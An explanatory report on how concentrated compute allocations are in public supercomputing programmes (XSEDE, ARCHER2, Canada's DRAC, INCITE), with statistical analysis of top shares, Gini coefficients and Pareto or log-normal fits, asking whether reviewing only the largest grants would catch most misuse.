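# How Unequal Compute Grants Are, and Whether Reviewing Only the Largest Is Enough

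## Compute grants, their sizes and what reviewers check

Public supercomputing programmes give researchers free time on large shared computers. Governments pay for most of the machines, universities and national laboratories run them, and scientists apply for hours on them. The hours a project receives are its allocation, or grant. Some grants cover a student's test runs or a class exercise. A few could keep a large part of a machine busy for months.

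A malicious user could use the same hardware to train a model that helps design a toxin, or to mine cryptocurrency at public expense. A programme concerned about such misuse has to decide which requests to review closely. The largest are the obvious candidates because they are few and account for much of the machine time. Whether reviewing only those is enough depends partly on how grants are awarded and what reviewers already check.

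### From a request to running jobs

In the United States, researchers can apply through the ACCESS programme for time on machines that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds in whole or in part. The principal investigator (PI), the researcher responsible for the project, submits a request that picks a size class and describes the work. If the request succeeds in any class but the largest, the project receives ACCESS Credits, which the PI must exchange for time on a particular machine. The organisation that operates the machine can approve, change or decline the exchange. The PI then adds accounts for the project's other users, who may be students or colleagues abroad, so that they can log in and run their jobs.

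Each machine has its own accounting unit, called the service unit (SU). In practice, an SU has often meant a core-hour, which is one processor core used for one hour. XSEDE (2019), the predecessor of ACCESS, explained that the SU began as a more flexible measure that could also charge for memory or disk, and came to mean a core-hour when parallel computers arrived. Later, a large cluster counted usage by whole nodes (boxes with many cores each), and demand surged for GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the chip most AI work runs on, used for one hour. The numbers in node-hour and GPU-hour requests were roughly a hundred times smaller than those in comparable core-hour requests. Sorting a list of awards by the printed figure will therefore rank large GPU grants below medium-sized grants measured in core-hours.

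A GPU-hour also provides more computing on some chips than on others. Canada accounts for this by weighting each chip by its performance, using a reference unit called the RGU. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide*, which covers the country's yearly allocation competition, counts an older A100 chip with 40 GB of memory as 4.0 RGUs and a newer H100 with 80 GB as 12.2. The minimum GPU request in the competition is 25 RGU-years (an RGU-year is one RGU for one year), which is about two H100s running all year, or some 18,000 GPU-hours.

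ACCESS sorts requests into four classes, and each higher class requires more of the applicant. The limits and paperwork below come from ACCESS's *Project Types*.

| Class | Credit limit | What the applicant writes | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | A short overview | Check of eligibility and of fit with the machine |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Check of eligibility and of fit with the machine |
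| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three pages | Merit review by panel members |
| Maximize | No limit; award in the machine's own units | Up to ten pages | Merit review by the full panel, every six months |

ACCESS gives the proposal length for Accelerate as three pages in one place and three to five in another. Applicants can request the three capped classes at any time and usually hear back within two weeks. They get up to half the credits at first and the rest after a progress report. Graduate students may lead projects in the two lowest classes. Maximize applicants have to report all the funding behind the work, wait for one of the two panel meetings held each year, and normally apply for renewal after twelve months. ACCESS sets no ceiling on Maximize awards, though the operator of a machine may.

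A PI can also hold a separate project for each research grant that has passed its own merit review. One person may therefore hold several modest allocations, so measuring size by project can understate that person's total.

### What the reviews examine

Merit review assesses a request's scientific value and whether the requested resources are justified. Technical review is narrower and checks whether the work suits the machine. Intensive misuse review would closely examine who will use the compute, what they will use it for, and what harm could follow.

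For a request to train a model on protein sequences, a merit panel would ask whether the method suits the research question and whether the applicant needs 200,000 GPU-hours. A technical reviewer would check whether the code runs well on the requested chips. Someone reviewing for misuse would ask whether the model could help a stranger design a toxin and who will be able to download it. The proposal might contain everything the merit panel and technical reviewer need but nothing about the toxin risk.

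Canada separates technical review from peer review more clearly than most programmes. Technical staff at the Digital Research Alliance of Canada and its partners confirm that the applicant has chosen a suitable system and that the software is available. They also look at how efficiently the code scales and give an opinion on whether the amount requested is reasonable. Peer reviewers then score whether the computational project is feasible, how well the resources match its objectives, and how likely it is to use them efficiently. The guide tells them to judge what research the applicant will do and what will come of it, not why it is important, and the scoring does not cover misuse.

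ACCESS is similar. It applies four criteria to every request and scrutinizes larger requests more closely. Reviewers check whether the methods are appropriate, whether the research plan is appropriate, whether the project will use the resources efficiently, and whether the work matches the research grant that supports it. None of these criteria is about harm. If a merit-reviewed grant already supports the project, the reviewers do not reassess its intellectual merit.

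XSEDE, which preceded ACCESS, followed the same practice. It convened about 60 computational scientists and told them to accept the scientific merits of any project that already had a merit-reviewed award. Requests of 10 million SUs or more usually got three to five reviewers and a discussion by the whole panel, while those below about a million core-hours typically went to two staff reviewers. XSEDE justified the panel discussion by the high demand for the machines and their low supply. ACCESS justifies its stricter review of the largest requests by the size of NSF's investment. In both programmes, scrutiny rises with size because the hours are scarce and expensive, and neither programme considered danger when setting its size classes.

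Such panels may still catch some misuse. A biologist who reads ten pages about viral proteins may well notice something alarming and speak up. But nobody has asked her to look for it, and a panel chosen to judge computational work may have no one who would recognise the problem.

Programmes check the people involved in grants of every size. ACCESS requires an affiliation with a known organisation and an email address that matches it. After an NSF notice in July 2025, it excluded unaffiliated individuals, and it now bars users associated with state sponsors of terrorism or with entities on several US government lists, including the Entity List used for export controls. PIs do much of the checking. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires them to vet everyone who joins their project and make sure that no research-security prohibition applies to them. ACCESS (2026) reports that NSF asked in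 February for a plan to verify the eligibility of international users before a project is approved. PIs would have to declare such users when requesting any type of allocation.

These rules come close to a light check, which is a short, largely automated review of identity, affiliation and stated purpose. They can stop a person whose institution is on a list, but they don't show what an eligible person will run.

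Two other safeguards are less direct. First, user agreements forbid misuse. The National Research Platform (NRP) agreement, for example, prohibits use for any unlawful purpose and any attempt to bypass security controls, but a dishonest user will sign it anyway. Second, ACCESS supports only work intended for open publication, and it makes the PI's name, the project title and the abstract public. This probably deters some people who would rather work unseen, although it depends on the abstract being honest.

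*Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force's plan for a national AI computing resource, did include ethical questions in the review of proposals. NSF and its partners launched a pilot of the resource in January 2024. The plan has the usual tiers of review. Staff would clear startup requests worth about $1,000 in under two weeks, and quarterly peer-review panels would judge larger research requests. The Task Force also wanted the operator to develop criteria for judging proposals on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and it set no size threshold for applying them. Reviewers using those criteria would catch a project that mishandles medical records, but it is less clear that they would catch one that builds a tool for breaking into hospital computer systems.

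### What a heavy tail looks like

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large items hold much of the total. Suppose a programme divides a million GPU-hours among ten projects. The largest gets 600,000 hours and the next gets 150,000. The other eight get 80,000, 50,000, 40,000, 30,000, 20,000, 15,000, 10,000 and 5,000.

The average grant here is 100,000 hours, but only two of the ten are that big, and the median is 35,000. The largest grant holds 60% of the compute and the top two hold 75%, so reviewing just those two would cover three quarters of the total. By contrast, if the heaviest of ten adults stepped out of a lift, the load would drop by perhaps a sixth. Statisticians have stricter definitions of "heavy-tailed", based on how slowly the probability of very large values falls, and ten numbers are too few to establish that any of them is met.

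### Two views of where the risk lies

Suppose a programme decides to add intensive misuse review but lacks the resources to apply it to every request. It sets a cut-off and fully examines only requests for grants above that size. The grants above the cut-off are the top tier, and those below it are the small grants. How much of the risk of misuse does this review cover?

On one view, reviewing only the largest grants would address most of the risk with little extra work. The worst misuses of a public supercomputer, such as training a capable and dangerous model from scratch, take a great deal of compute, and a handful of projects hold most of the available compute. At XSEDE, research allocations, the class that went to expert review, typically accounted for 95% of use. Large applicants already write long proposals and wait months for a panel, so a few more questions add little to their burden.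 Spreading the same effort over hundreds of student projects would allow only a cursory look at each and deter the newcomers whom the small classes exist to attract.

The opposing view is that a project's potential for harm need not rise with the compute it uses. Adapting an existing model to a bad purpose can take far less machine time than building one, and running a finished model can take less still. An applicant with something to hide can also read the rules and ask for an amount just below the cut-off. Programmes also know least about the projects in their small classes. An Explore project is assessed on a short overview, whereas a panel sees a Maximize project's funding, plans and past results. If this view is right, reviewing only the top tier covers the applicants the programme already knows best and misses the many others.

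In the ten-grant example, reviewing the two largest grants covers 75% of the risk if expected harm rises in proportion to hours, and 20% if every grant carries the same expected harm regardless of size.

The nearest thing to a published case for reviewing public compute grants by size is Stanford's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021). It proposed giving most researchers a base level of compute without case-by-case review. Anyone who wanted more compute, or access to restricted data, would have to submit an ethics impact statement. For everyone else there would be a complaints process, and researchers could lose access for manifest and serious violations. When an interviewer asked how the system would guard against bad actors, Jennifer King, one of the blueprint's principal authors, gave the ethics statement as the first recommendation (Stanford Law School,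 *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National Research Cloud*).

This gives only limited support to the size-based approach. Ho and colleagues argue mainly from administrative ease, because applicants for large amounts already go through a custom application to which an ethics statement is easy to add. They do not claim that large projects carry most of the danger, and their second trigger, restricted data, does not depend on size. Some of their doubts about reviewing everyone in advance also apply to large projects. Research designs change after approval, and ethical standards for AI are vague enough that a government reviewer could end up policing academic speech. In a separate chapter on cybersecurity, they describe people who pose as researchers to collect cloud credits and use them for other purposes. This kind of fraud does not require a large grant, and an ethics statement would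 do little to prevent it.

The view that small grants are the real gap seems to have no comparable advocate among writers on public compute grants. Its arguments come from the wider debate on compute thresholds, the rules that attach duties to AI models above a set amount of training compute. The closest existing practice is NSF's request about international users, which covers allocations of every size but concerns only who the users are. An eligible researcher who wants 400,000 credits is still not asked what harm the work could do.

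## Measuring how much compute the largest grants hold

The case for reviewing only the largest grants relies on a few projects holding most of the machine time. Anyone with a programme's list of awards can check this with simple arithmetic. But the result depends on what counts as one grant, and published statistics often count grants differently from how reviewers encounter them.

### Top shares and the choices behind them

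A top share is the fraction of all compute held by a given percentage of grants, counting from the largest. You can find it by sorting the grants from largest to smallest, keeping a running total of their sizes, and dividing each running total by the total for all grants. For the ten grants in the earlier example, the results are 60%, 75%, 83%, 88% and so on, so the largest two grants, or 20%, have a top share of 75%. If a programme reviews every grant above a cut-off size and none below it, the top share of the reviewed grants is also the programme's compute coverage, which is the share of total compute in reviewed grants.

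Before ranking grants, an analyst has to choose a unit, a period and a measure of size. The unit could be a project, a project's award on one machine, all of an investigator's projects combined, or a job, which is a single run of a program. Merging smaller units into bigger ones never lowers the total held by the top ten, so the ten investigators with the most compute time have at least as much as the ten largest projects. The effect on the share held by the top 1% is harder to predict, because merging also shortens the list, leaving fewer names in the top 1%.

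The number of XSEDE grants can vary widely depending on how they are counted. Wang, von Laszewski and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a Scientific Impact Measuring Framework for Large Computing Facilities*, compared the size of XSEDE projects with the publications of the people on them. Of the roughly 6,300 projects they analyzed, only about 90 belonged to campus champions, the university staff who help local researchers get started on the national machines. Simakov, White and colleagues (2018), in *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD*, counted a project once for every machine it had time on. In data running to the end of 2016, they found 3,273 campus champion allocations, about a quarter of all those they counted. Presumably each champion's project had a little time on many machines so that colleagues could try them out.

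*Storage Utilization in the Long Tail of Science* reports that 98% of the jobs on XSEDE machines in 2013 used 1,024 cores or fewer, and that these jobs took more than half of the CPU time. Job sizes are a poor guide to grant sizes, because a project can use the same number of hours by running one job on 10,000 cores or 10,000 jobs on one core each. Reviewers decide on requests, and the published unit closest to a request is the project, or the project on one machine.

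Compute grants can look more unequal over five years than in any one round of applications because awards accumulate. A group that wins a large renewal every year has a larger total with each year counted, while a student's single award stays the same size.

A programme can measure a grant's size by the hours it awarded or the hours the project used. Reviewers act before the work starts, so they know only the amount requested or awarded. Use can differ a good deal from the award, because some projects leave hours unused and a few use more than they were awarded.

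### The Lorenz curve, the Gini coefficient and the joint ratio

A single curve or number is sometimes a useful summary of the whole spread of grant sizes. Feitelson's *Metrics for Mass-Count Disparity* builds several such measures from two distributions. The count distribution gives, for any size x, the fraction of items no larger than x. The mass distribution gives the fraction of the total that those items hold. If all grants were about the same size, the two distributions would nearly coincide. In a heavy-tailed programme they are far apart, because most grants are small but large grants hold most of the core-hours.

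The Lorenz curve shows what share of the compute the smallest 10% of grants hold, then the smallest 20%, and so on up to 100%. If all grants were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and that diagonal. It is 0 when all grants are equal and close to 1 when a single grant out of many holds nearly all the compute. The ten grants in the example have a Gini of 0.68.

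Feitelson's joint ratio generalises the 80/20 rule. It is the pair of percentages p/(100 − p) for which the top p% of items hold (100 − p)% of the total. Formally, it occurs at the size x where the count distribution equals one minus the mass distribution. In the ten-grant example, the top 20% of grants hold 75% of the compute and the top 30% hold 83%, so linear interpolation gives a joint ratio of about 23/77.

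Feitelson gives four joint ratios for comparison: 40/60 for a bell curve whose standard deviation is half its mean, 32/68 for an exponential distribution, 11/89 for file sizes in a large 1993 survey of Unix systems, and 3/97 for the running times of processes on one university server. Two cruder measures are N½, the percentage of items, counting from the largest, that together hold half the total, and W½, the percentage of the total that the smaller half of the items hold. Feitelson advises that data with values above a few percentage points on these two measures are not highly skewed.

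A programme can't work out from any of these measures how many requests it would have to read. Two programmes can have the same Gini coefficient but quite different top shares. A few top shares, each given with the number of grants it covers, are more useful for setting a cut-off than any summary number.

### XSEDE's awards from 2011 to 2016

Simakov and colleagues published unusually complete figures for XSEDE. Between July 2011 and December 2016, the programme made 13,226 allocations totalling 7,921 million SUs. This count treats each project on each machine as a separate allocation.

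| Group | Share of allocations | SUs awarded (millions) | Share of SUs | Median award (SUs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 133 | 1.0% | 2,816 | 36% | 17.1 million |
| Largest 662 | 5.0% | 5,470 | 69% | 5.2 million |
| Largest 3,525 | 26.7% | 7,441 | 94% | 640,000 |
| Smallest 3,512 | 26.6% | 49 | 0.6% | 10,000 |
| All 13,226 | 100% | 7,921 | 100% | 50,000 |

Simakov and colleagues call the groups of 3,525 and 3,512 allocations the top and bottom 25%. Each contains about 27% of the allocations, probably because many awards at each cutoff were the same round size. The 6,189 allocations between these two groups hold about 5% of the SUs.

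The list spans five and a half years, so the largest 133 come to about 24 a year and the largest 662 to about 120. Reviewing 120 allocations a year would have covered 69% of the awarded compute. Getting from there to 94% would have meant reviewing about 640 a year. (A programme that looked again at every renewal would have had more to do.)

The medians provide extra points on the curve. Half of the largest 662 allocations were 5.2 million SUs or less, so those 331 held at most about 1,720 million SUs in total. The other 331 must then have held at least 47% of the programme's total. By the same reasoning, the 1,760 or so allocations of 640,000 SUs and above held at least about 80%. This method is useful because many programmes publish a median for each class of award and nothing else about the sizes within it.

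The table gives only a few points on the Lorenz curve, so the other measures can only be bounded. Joining the points with straight lines gives a Gini of 0.83, and the true value must be higher because the real curve lies below those lines. Whatever the curve's shape between the points, the joint ratio lies between 8/92 and 17/83. Between 190 and 360 of the largest allocations held half of the compute, and the smaller half of the allocations held no more than about 3%. The distribution is highly skewed by Feitelson's standard.

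Simakov and colleagues also break the awards down by type. The three research types, labelled XRAC, TRAC and Research, together make up 31% of the allocations and 91% of the SUs. Startup awards are 40% of the allocations and 4% of the SUs, and campus champion awards are 24% and 3.5%. A programme could use the research types as a cut-off, which would be easy to administer because every request already has a type. Sorting by size would be slightly more efficient, because the 3,525 largest allocations of any type hold a bit more of the compute than the 4,134 research allocations.

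Percentages of allocations also depend on which other allocations are on the list. Suppose an analyst left out the campus champion awards because they were for trying out machines. About 9,950 allocations would remain, and the 662 largest would be 6.7% of the list instead of 5%, although the awards and the work of reviewing them would be the same. The number of grants therefore needs to be given along with the percentage.

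### Where the published figures can mislead

Simakov and colleagues report in their summary that 27% of XSEDE projects account for 73% of use, which is the best-known concentration figure for XSEDE. They ranked the projects by something other than total use, so 73% is not the share used by the largest 27% of projects.

For that calculation they gave every project a "depth", the number of cores in the largest job it ever ran. They then found the depth at which the percentage of projects above it and the percentage of use above it added up to 100, which was 1,023 cores. The 27% are therefore the projects that ran at least one job on more than 1,023 cores. Some of them may have used few hours overall, and a project that ran a million small jobs and no large ones would be in the other 73%. This method suited their question, which was how far the machines served work that needs thousands of cores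 at once.

The 73% figure badly understates the share of compute used by the largest quarter of projects. Ranking projects by total use gives the top 27% the largest share that any ranking could, so they must have accounted for at least 73% of use and probably much more. The table of awards isn't quite comparable, because it covers allocations and awarded hours rather than projects and used hours, but its largest 27% of allocations hold 94% of the SUs.

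Counting each machine separately has the opposite effect from merging, because it makes the table understate how much the largest few hundred projects hold. A project with 4 million SUs on each of two machines appears in the table as two allocations of 4 million, but a reviewer would probably see it as one project of 8 million. Calculating the size of the understatement would require the project-level list.

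SUs are also specific to each machine, and a core-hour on an old machine did less computing than one on a new machine. Simakov and colleagues convert to a common unit in most of their usage charts but keep the local units in their tables of awards. Kraken, an older machine in Tennessee that went offline in 2014, had 770 allocations, about 6% of the list, but a quarter of all the SUs. Its average award was 2.5 million SUs, compared with 580,000 on the newer Comet in San Diego. Some of the grants at the very top of the list probably rank there because their machines had slow cores. Wrangler, the only machine in the awards data that charged by the node-hour, had too few SUs to affect the totals.

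The tables' totals also differ slightly. The breakdown by type adds up to 13,524 allocations and 7,731 million SUs, which is 298 more allocations and 190 million fewer SUs than in the overall table. Projects that changed type over the years could account for the extra allocations, but not for the missing SUs. The difference is too small to change any conclusion here. Research awards make up 89% of the SUs if one uses the larger total, instead of 91%.

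### Fitting a Pareto law

Estimating the coverage of a cut-off between the published points, or the top shares of a programme that publishes very little, requires a formula for the whole distribution. People usually use the Pareto law, or power law, under which the fraction of grants larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). With α = 1, half as many grants exceed 2 million SUs as exceed 1 million, and a quarter as many exceed 4 million. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

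For a Pareto law the top share has a simple form. The largest fraction p of the grants hold a fraction

p^(1 − 1/α)

of the compute, provided α is greater than 1. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives this from two facts: the fraction of grants above a size x falls as x^(−α), and the share of the compute above x falls as x^(−(α − 1)). Eliminating x between them gives the formula. (The derivation there uses an exponent one larger than the α here, which is a common source of confusion when comparing published values.) An α of about 1.16 gives the 80/20 rule.

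Each line of the XSEDE table can be solved for α. The largest 1% of allocations hold 36% of the compute, which implies an α of 1.29. The largest 5% hold 69%, which implies 1.14, and the share held by the largest 27% implies 1.05. If a single Pareto law described the awards, the three values would agree. Using any one of them for the whole distribution leads to large errors elsewhere. An α of 1.05 predicts that the largest 1% hold 80% of the compute instead of 36%, and an α of 1.29 predicts that the largest 5% hold 51% instead of 69%.

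Most claims about power laws concern only the tail, but a rough check using the table suggests that the large awards don't follow one either. Within the largest 3,525 allocations, the top 662 hold 74% of the group's SUs, which gives an α of 1.23. Within those 662, the top 133 hold 51%, which gives an α of 1.71. In a Pareto tail α would stay constant, whereas here it rises because the tail gets steadily thinner towards the top.

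Feitelson's work explains why a Pareto law fits the whole list poorly. A Pareto law with α above 1 has a long tail but only modest inequality between the tail and the rest. At α = 1.5, its joint ratio is 32/68, the same as for an exponential distribution. Real computer workloads tend to have many more small items than a Pareto law allows, and so does XSEDE, which has thousands of startup awards of around 50,000 SUs.

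### Fitting a log-normal

The log-normal distribution does better. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the one number that sets its inequality is σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm. The largest fraction p of the grants then hold a share

Φ(σ − z),

where Φ(y) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below y, and z is the point on that curve with a fraction p above it. For the largest 5%, z is 1.64.

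The formula comes from weighting each grant by its size, which gives the distribution of grant sizes for a randomly chosen core-hour. On a log scale, this distribution is a bell curve with the same width as the original curve for grants, but its centre is σ standard deviations higher. A cut-off z standard deviations above the original centre is therefore only z − σ standard deviations above the new one.

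The XSEDE points give similar values of σ: 1.95 from the largest 1%, 2.14 from the largest 5% and 2.17 from the largest 27%. With σ at 2.15, a grant one standard deviation above the median on the log scale is 8.6 times the median. For a log-normal, the smaller share in the joint ratio is 1 − Φ(σ/2), which reproduces Feitelson's values of 23/77 for σ = 1.5 and 7/93 for σ = 3. For XSEDE it gives about 14/86, close to the Unix files, and the corresponding Gini is 0.87. The log-normal curve is a decent guide for cut-offs between the largest 5% and 27% of allocations, and it puts the largest 10% at about 81% of the compute.

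The log-normal fits poorly at the extreme top. With σ at 2.15, it predicts that the largest 1% of allocations hold 43% of the compute, but they hold 36%. Their sizes also vary less than predicted. Their mean is 21 million SUs and their median 17 million, a ratio of 1.2 where the log-normal predicts 1.7. Simakov and colleagues also report the variance of the sizes, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 million SUs within this group. Given that spread, the 13 largest allocations can have held at most 9% of the programme's compute, whereas the log-normal predicts 17% and a Pareto law with α = 1.29 predicts 21%. A reviewer therefore could not have covered most of XSEDE's compute by spending a week on a handful of very large allocations, because covering that much took hundreds.

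The most likely reason for the thin top is that machines are finite. A log-normal has no upper limit, but an award cannot exceed what the machine can deliver, and the operator has other users to serve. Trestles, a San Diego machine, had 780 allocations over the period, totaling 229 million SUs. An average award from XSEDE's top 1% would have been 9% of that total. An award of 100 million SUs would have been less than a tenth of the machine's total only on Kraken and Stampede, the two biggest machines. Counting by machine also thins the top, because it splits the very largest projects into separate awards.

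Another possible reason is that the list mixes small startup awards with research awards, so a single bell curve is unlikely to fit. If the 662 largest allocations were all research awards, which is almost certainly close to the truth, then within the research awards alone the largest 662 give a σ of about 1.8 and the largest 133 give a σ of about 1.6. Both are well below 2.15, so the mixing accounts for a good part of the overall inequality, but the thinning towards the top remains.

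The log-normal also fits poorly at the bottom of the list, though less badly. The smallest 27% of grants hold 0.6% of the compute, about twice what the log-normal predicts. Applicants rarely go through the paperwork for a few hundred core-hours, so award sizes have something of a floor as well as a ceiling.

### Why a value of α near 1 is treacherous

When α is 1 or less, a Pareto law has no finite mean. Any actual list of grants still has an average, but the largest grants determine it. As *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains, the average can then vary enormously from one sample to the next, and the share held by the top 1%, or any other top fraction, rises towards 100% as the sample grows.

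Just above 1 the mean exists, but the behaviour is nearly as bad. With 13,226 grants drawn from a Pareto law with α = 1.05, the expected size of the single largest grant is more than 60% of the expected total. A year in which that grant arrived and a year in which it didn't would have completely different top shares, with no change in the programme's policy. (XSEDE's largest allocation cannot have been more than about 2% of its total, which is one more sign that no such law was at work.)

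Small errors in α also matter, because the predicted share of the largest 1% falls from 80% at α = 1.05 to 66% at 1.10 and 46% at 1.20. α is hard to estimate precisely from a short tail. By the standard formula, an estimate of 1.29 from 133 grants has a standard error of about 0.11. Within one standard error of that estimate, the predicted share of the largest 1% ranges from 27% to 50%.

A share calculated from a complete list of awards is a fact about that programme in that period, and has none of this uncertainty. The uncertainty arises when someone uses a fitted curve to predict next year's awards, or those of another programme.

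### Testing a fit

The traditional way to look for a power law, drawing a straight line through the sizes plotted on logarithmic axes, is unreliable. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) generated 10,000 numbers from a known power law with an exponent of 2.5 (1.5 in the notation used here) and fitted lines to the histograms. The lines gave exponents of between 1.2 and 1.5, with small error bars that did not reflect the error. They also plotted 100 draws each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight.

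Their procedure has three steps, the first of which finds where the tail starts and how steep it is. For each candidate starting size, one estimates α by maximum likelihood from the n grants at or above it, which in the notation used here means dividing n by the sum of ln(size / starting size) over those grants. One then measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted law, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. After trying every candidate, one keeps the starting size with the smallest gap.

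The second step tests whether the fit is plausible. This means generating a few thousand artificial lists that follow the fitted law above the starting size, fitting each one from scratch in the same way, and recording its gap. The p-value is the fraction of artificial lists whose gap is larger than that of the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value therefore favors the hypothesis, which is the reverse of how most readers will have seen p-values used.

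Passing this test is only weak evidence for a power law, because another distribution may fit just as well. The third step therefore compares the power law with an alternative, such as the log-normal, by calculating which one makes the observed data more likely. A further calculation shows whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce. Often it is not, and the data cannot show which distribution fits better.

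A programme with a few dozen large grants a year can't learn much from this procedure because it needs more data. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations in the tail to estimate the exponent, and about 1,000 to find the starting size in a difficult case. In their trials with 100 observations or fewer, the test failed to rule out a power law even when the data came from a log-normal or exponential distribution.

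XSEDE's full list would be long enough for the test, but the published table has too few points, so the comparison above between the Pareto and the log-normal is only a check on consistency. The full list would also have clusters at round numbers. The median startup award was exactly 50,000 SUs, and the median XRAC award was exactly 500,000. Each cluster puts a step in the cumulative curve that no smooth law can follow, and a long list will fail the test for that reason alone. Clusters can also affect the joint ratio, which Feitelson notes is undefined if a large cluster sits exactly at the size where the ratio should fall. For XSEDE, that size is around 600,000 SUs, close enough to the cluster at 500,000 that the 14/86 ratio should be treated as approximate.

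A programme choosing a cut-off for its own awards can skip the fitting because it has the list of grants. It can sort them by compute, try a cut-off, then count the grants above it and add up the compute they hold.

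## How concentrated public programmes are now

The XSEDE award data end in 2016. Newer figures from the UK, Canada and the United States show that programmes differ widely in how much compute goes to their largest projects and in how much of a machine's time they allocate through awards.

### ARCHER2, where ten projects hold most of the time

ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, runs mostly on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. Its *Monthly Reporting* gives the time allocated to every project from April to June 2026 in compute units (CUs), where one CU is one hour on one node. Projects held 12.45 million CUs in total, 97% of what the machine could deliver in the quarter.

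The list contains 186 projects, counting the four that appear twice only once. The two largest hold 37% of the allocated CUs, the four largest hold 54% and the ten largest hold 72%. Reviewing the largest 44 would cover 95%. The smallest 93 projects, half the list, hold less than 0.5%. They include 19 pump-priming projects, small awards from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) that let researchers try the machine out. Those 19 together hold 0.2%.

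In percentage terms, compute is about as concentrated on ARCHER2 as it was on XSEDE. The largest 1% of projects on ARCHER2 hold 37% of the compute and the largest 5% hold 70%. On XSEDE, the largest 1% of allocations held 36% and the largest 5% held 69%. But the largest 5% on ARCHER2 is nine projects, compared with 662 allocations on XSEDE, and a reviewer could read nine proposals closely in a week or two.

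This is about the strongest evidence one could expect for the view that reviewing the largest grants takes little work, but the nine largest projects are all consortium allocations, large awards that a research community divides among its own members. The eleven consortia on the list hold 73% of the CUs. Among the other 175 projects, the ten largest hold 43% of that group's CUs and the largest tenth hold 61%, compared with 83% for the largest tenth of the full list. ARCHER2 is therefore much less concentrated among ordinary projects, and the project table doesn't show how the consortia divide their time.

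ARCHER2 also scales each award to the three months of the report, assuming the project uses its time evenly. A project with 400,000 CUs for a year appears with about 100,000. This keeps repeated awards from accumulating as they do in XSEDE's five-year list, but it hides how long an award lasts. A three-year award and a one-year award look identical if they provide the same amount per quarter, although the three-year project can run a much larger computation before its renewal needs approval.

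### Canada's GPU competition and the time outside it

ARCHER2 allocates nearly all its time to projects, but Canada leaves much of its GPU time unallocated. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada reports that it awarded 13,673 of its 19,475 RGU-years of GPU capacity in the 2025 competition. The other 30% was open to opportunistic use, meaning that anyone with an account can run jobs on spare capacity on any of the national systems without an award. No amount is guaranteed, but many groups use as much as the competition's minimum request, and some use more.

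Even if the Alliance closely reviewed every award it made, it would therefore cover at most 70% of its GPU capacity, down from 81% in 2024. For ordinary processors, the share fell from 81% to 59%. New machines had roughly tripled both kinds of capacity, and processor requests came to less than the machines could supply. But applicants asked for 43,862 RGU-years of GPU time, more than twice the capacity, so the Alliance presumably chose to keep some GPU time free or could not match its chips to the ones people wanted.

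The share of capacity that a review of awards could cover, at most, also varies by machine. The Alliance awarded 44% of the GPU capacity on Trillium, in Toronto, and 101% on Narval, in Quebec, where it promised slightly more than the machine could deliver. A reviewer who looked only at awards would miss more than half of Trillium's GPU capacity and, going by the amounts awarded, none of Narval's.

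The Alliance's annual report gives GPU totals for each machine but no project sizes. Those are in a separate list, linked from the top of the report. The index of *RAC Annual Reports* also includes results for 2026. Anyone using such a list to calculate the largest projects' share of GPU time should first remove the projects with none, since many applicants want only processors, storage or cloud servers. Leaving them in would add hundreds of zeros to the bottom of the ranking and overstate the share held by the largest 10%.

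The totals give a lower limit for the average award. If all 702 applications had received GPU time, the average would have been 19.5 RGU-years. Fewer projects than that received any, so the true average must be higher. A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026) reports a small award from the following year. A Dalhousie University project applying AI to dairy and poultry farming received 558 core-years and 10 RGU-years on Narval. Ten RGU-years is about two and a half A100 chips running all year. It would take more than 1,300 awards of that size to use up the GPU time that the Alliance awarded in 2025, nearly twice the number of applications, so some awards must be a good deal bigger.

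An award can also be much smaller than the request. In 2025 the Alliance awarded 31% of the GPU time applicants requested, taking into account each application's score and the group's past GPU use, size and field. It also warns that most applicants ask for more GPU time than they need. A cut-off based on the amount requested would therefore select different projects from one based on the amount awarded. Reviewers see the requested amount, which partly reflects the applicant's optimism.

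### INCITE, where the awards are nearly equal

The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme supports very large computational projects. It distributes 60% of the time on three GPU machines: Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Aurora and Polaris at Argonne. OLCF, the facility that runs Frontier, reports that INCITE received 143 proposals for 2026 and accepted 75. INCITE (2026) gives the size of each award in its project fact sheets.

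Awards are measured in node-hours, but a Frontier node has four GPUs and an Aurora node has six of another make, so each machine needs its own ranking. Among 67 of the 75 projects, there are 46 Frontier awards, totalling 33.8 million node-hours. The largest is 1.4 million node-hours, or 4% of the total, and the five largest make up 18%. The smaller half of the awards make up 34%, compared with less than half a percent for the smaller half of ARCHER2's projects. It takes 17 of the 46 awards to cover half of the Frontier time, compared with four out of 186 on ARCHER2.

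Aurora is somewhat less equal. Its 33 awards among the same projects total 24.9 million node-hours, and the three largest hold 25%. The largest is 3 million node-hours, or 12% of the total, for AuroraGPT, an Argonne project that builds language models for science that could have 400 billion parameters or more. The largest award on the list is therefore for AI training, the kind of work a misuse reviewer would most want to see.

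The other eight projects could change these shares by several percentage points, but they would have to be many times bigger than any award on the list to make INCITE resemble ARCHER2. Adding up each project's node-hours across machines changes the shares more, because several of the biggest projects have time on two or three machines. The largest tenth of the 67 projects then holds about 25% of the total. This sum is crude because it treats node-hours on all three machines as equal, but a reviewer would normally see the combined project.

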